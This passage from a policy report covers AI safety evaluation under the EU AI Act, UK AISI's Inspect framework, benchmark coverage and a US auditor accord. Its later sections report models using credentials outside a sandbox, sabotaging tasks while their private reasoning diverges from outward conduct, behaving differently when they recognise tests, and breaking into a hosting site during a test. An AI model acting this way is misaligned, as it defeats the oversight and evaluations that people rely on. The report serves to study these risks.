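The bank's dashboard comes closest to an example. COMPL-AI covers environmental impact with a form that asks about the resources used to train a model. VERA also measures the electricity used to run the tests, which for one model was 0.0169 kilowatt-hours, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in an hour and three-quarters. Training uses far more. If reviewers accepted the test figure and stopped asking about training, a tool would have displaced a useful question. Quériaux and colleagues warn against reading the figure that way, and nothing suggests that the bank's reviewers do.

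The postponement lets researchers collect better evidence by asking companies now which legal reviews and product tests they pay for, and asking again after December 2027. If companies that rely on checkers have cut their testing more than similar companies that don't, the case that checkers displace testing would be much stronger.

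## Safety tests for the most capable AI models

Legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk products such as hiring software, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already released by then, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Harmonised standards for general-purpose models were also missing, so the EU published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025.

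### What the Code asks developers to evaluate

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that the Act gives these developers: evaluating their models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the models against cyberattack and physical theft. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out how to fulfil them. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting for nine months, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

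Developers who sign must examine four risks in particular:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of human control over the model.

For each risk, the Code directs developers to a list of capabilities (things a model can do, such as find a flaw in a program) and propensities (things it tends to do, such as invent facts). Developers must also consider how people will use the model, because a model that can write malicious code is more dangerous with internet access.

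Under the chapter, signatories should use methods that are "at least the state of the art" unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Its examples include question sets, red teaming, simulations, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but it doesn't name a benchmark or a program.

The phrase "state of the art" can't go out of date the way a version number in the EU's signature rules can, but somebody has to decide what it means. Officials will most easily recognise the methods that several developers already use, so a test that becomes popular early could end up defining the duty without appearing in any legal text.

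Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission tells developers that they "can rely on this chapter to comply" with the duties for systemic risk, and CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways. However, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) points out that signing does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission can still find a signatory's tests inadequate. The main benefit of signing is that the developer and the Commission start from an agreed list of what to discuss.

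### How Inspect runs a test

Developers and evaluators need software to run their tests, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives away a framework called Inspect. Suppose Ruth, a hypothetical evaluator, wants to know whether a new model can break into computers. In Inspect she writes a *task*, which UK AISI defines as a combination of three parts:

1. The *dataset* holds the problems and their correct answers. Ruth has 40 practice servers, each with a code word hidden in a protected file.
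2. The *solver* controls how the model works on a problem. Ruth lets it type commands on an isolated copy of the server and stops it after 50 steps.
3. The *scorer* decides whether the model succeeded. Here it only has to compare the model's answer with the code word. For an open-ended answer, Ruth could have a second language model do the grading.

Inspect runs the 40 problems and saves a log of each attempt. Ruth should read some of the logs, because the model may have found a code word she left in an unprotected file by mistake. Singapore's kit for testing agents also advises reading some of the logs.

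Her settings affect the result as much as the problems do. If the model has a 25% chance of solving each problem and she allows one attempt, it should score about 25%. If she allows five independent attempts and counts any success, the expected score is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. An attacker who can try as often as he likes is closer to the second.

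Inspect does not determine what Ruth measures, and the tests come separately. UK AISI's *Inspect* guide, which credits Meridian Labs as co-developer, advertises more than 200 ready-made evaluations of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. Many are in an add-on package, *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, which includes some of Google DeepMind's tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer could truthfully report that it had tested a model with the British government's software even if it had run only a quiz on capital cities.

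In practice the framework influences the choice of tests, because a ready-made test takes minutes to start and a new one may take months to write. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect. They hope it will become the industry standard, which would lower costs for new testing firms and give British ones a pool of staff who know the software. These benefits are the increasing returns in Arthur's model, and the paper treats them as a policy goal.

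For now, Inspect has no legal force, and UK AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access as a gap.

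The institute's methods could still influence formal rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says it does not wish to impose requirements but hopes to establish practices that could later inform formal standards. It also belongs to a network of public institutes whose members include the EU, the United States and Singapore. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first shared guidance on evaluation in July 2026. EU officials can consult that guidance when interpreting "state of the art".

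### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues measured how much of the Code's list is covered by popular public benchmarks. They searched the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for benchmarks these companies used, selected five, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions |
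|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 |

The researchers wanted to label every question with the capabilities and propensities it tested, out of 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the Code. Nearly 200,000 questions were too many to label by hand, so experts labelled a sample of 597, and the researchers checked three language models against them. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts matches that would happen by chance:

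kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of items and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so it labelled the full set. These are some of the results:

| Subject in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
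| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

Two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them, also had no questions.

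Prandi and colleagues also calculated each subject's share within each benchmark and averaged those shares across the six benchmarks, so that TruthfulQA's 790 questions counted as much as MMLU's 115,700. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability. A question can have several labels, so the shares for all subjects add up to more than 100%.

Even the well-covered subjects have thinner coverage than one would expect from their question counts. Most of the hallucination questions are MMLU exam questions, which count because a wrong answer is a false statement. A model that doesn't know the date of a treaty has a different fault from one that invents a court case, but both are labelled hallucination. The loss-of-control category has 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total. Of these, 813 are classed as misalignment with human values, but they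 mostly test whether the model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

### How far to trust the figures

MMLU and BBQ supply 89% of the questions, so the raw totals mostly describe those two. The MMLU count of 115,700 also seems inflated. It matches the full MMLU download, which includes 99,842 training questions gathered from other sources, but developers report scores on a test of about 14,000 questions. If the researchers counted the training questions, about half of their 194,955 questions never contribute to a published score.

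Some labels look wrong too. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. Most of the questions are difficult ones in subjects such as mathematics and physics, so it is hard to see how three-quarters of the exam could test for that.

The check against human labels can't show how accurately Gemini identifies the rarest subjects. Judging by the study's totals, a sample of 597 would contain only about 50 capability labels, few if any of them on evading oversight. The counts of zero are believable even without that check, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't give a model access to another computer and so can't test whether it would copy itself there.

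The choice of benchmarks matters more. All six are general-purpose tests, written mainly to compare knowledge, reasoning or a single fault such as bias. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, which are relevant to automated AI research. Their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but these are not among the six. The researchers acknowledge that they also excluded the private tests that developers run or commission. They rightly conclude that popular public benchmarks can't satisfy the Code by themselves, and the same applies to COMPL-AI to the extent that it relies on such benchmarks. The study doesn't show that developers leave the other risks untested.

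### What developers and outside evaluators test

The private tests cover much of what the public benchmarks miss. UK AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers describe their own tests in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. In tests that Help Net Security described in November 2026, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model was not supposed to leave. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

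UK AISI has also tested whether Claude models sabotage the work they are given. In some scenarios, the task history already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match its outward conduct in 65% of cases. For example, it might plan sabotage but present the work as harmless. The figure for two other Claude models was 5% to 8%, and the institute doesn't know what caused the difference. None of the six benchmarks could have detected this behaviour, because they score only answers.

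There is therefore little sign that public benchmarks have displaced tests for dangerous behaviour, but those tests face other pressures. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with the pace of new releases and the rising cost of computing power. The tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test. If realistic tests become too expensive or risky, developers may be tempted to fall back on cheap question sets, and displacement would then become a concern.

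Private tests, unlike MMLU, use scenarios chosen by each developer, so an outsider can't tell whether a 3% failure rate at one company is better than 6% at another.

### When a model recognises the test

A fixed test would make results comparable, but its scores can become misleading. One long-standing problem is *contamination*, in which the questions and answers end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping their questions secret.

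Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the model can recognize it from the situation. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect signs of a test, such as a practice server with no real users or an email that offers an improbably convenient chance to blackmail someone. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, attributes this recognition to a general ability to reason about circumstances, which models acquire in training. That ability also helps them with ordinary work, so developers can't simply remove it.

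Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of the cases where it suspects nothing and never does so when it suspects a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the tester will observe

observed rate = (1 − r) × 10%

At r = 30% the tester measures a rate of 7%, and at r = 95% a rate of 0.5%. Anyone comparing the two results would conclude the model had become fourteen times safer, although its behaviour towards unsuspecting users had not changed.

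Real models are harder to classify, and one that suspects a test may still behave normally. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. UK AISI found that every model in its sabotage study could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked to, but that finding doesn't show how often they do so unasked. The sandbox results above are ambiguous in the same way. Mythos 5.2 may well be more careful than Mythos 5, but it also expressed suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

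The Institute for Security and Technology therefore wants oversight to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, monitoring and incident response. A *monitor* is typically another AI model that reads an agent's actions, and often the reasoning the agent writes as it works, so that the monitor can stop the agent before it does harm.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports UK AISI's findings from testing models before release. Many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains what this means for oversight.

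A rule that named a particular test would be especially vulnerable because developers would run the test on every model, descriptions of it would spread online, and later models could learn to recognize it from those descriptions. In the radiation rule, an outdated sampling guide could stay in force for decades because a chimney can't change its emissions in response to being tested.

### The auditors due by 31 December

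The US government has so far left the choice of tests to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

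- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

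The accord's requirements, as Mascellino summarises them, mention cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. They name no benchmark, software or passing score, and neither do the December commitments. Most of those commitments are process checks that a company can meet by appointing someone, writing a plan or holding a meeting. Whether and how anyone measures a model's behaviour depends on the controls each company writes for itself.

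Companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may begin work before there are agreed standards to audit against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to another gap in the accord by asking who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is fair, as the disputes over auditors under New York's hiring law show.

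Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

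Unlike a fixed test, embedded evaluators can change a scenario when a model starts to recognise it, read internal logs, and ask why the company dropped a planned test. Their findings will be harder to compare across companies, and the arrangement lasts only as long as the company permits it. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks, but METR's staff lack those examiners' legal powers.

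The accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so these groups might fill the role. Companies without such an arrangement have less than a month to find one. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

California already requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to write and publish their own safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements this law will affect AI governance well beyond California. An auditor hired in late December will have little time to write new tests for sabotage or loss of control, but Inspect and its collection of ready-made tests are free to download. If California's legislature or Congress later wants to name specific tests, it will probably start with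 the ones auditors are using by then.
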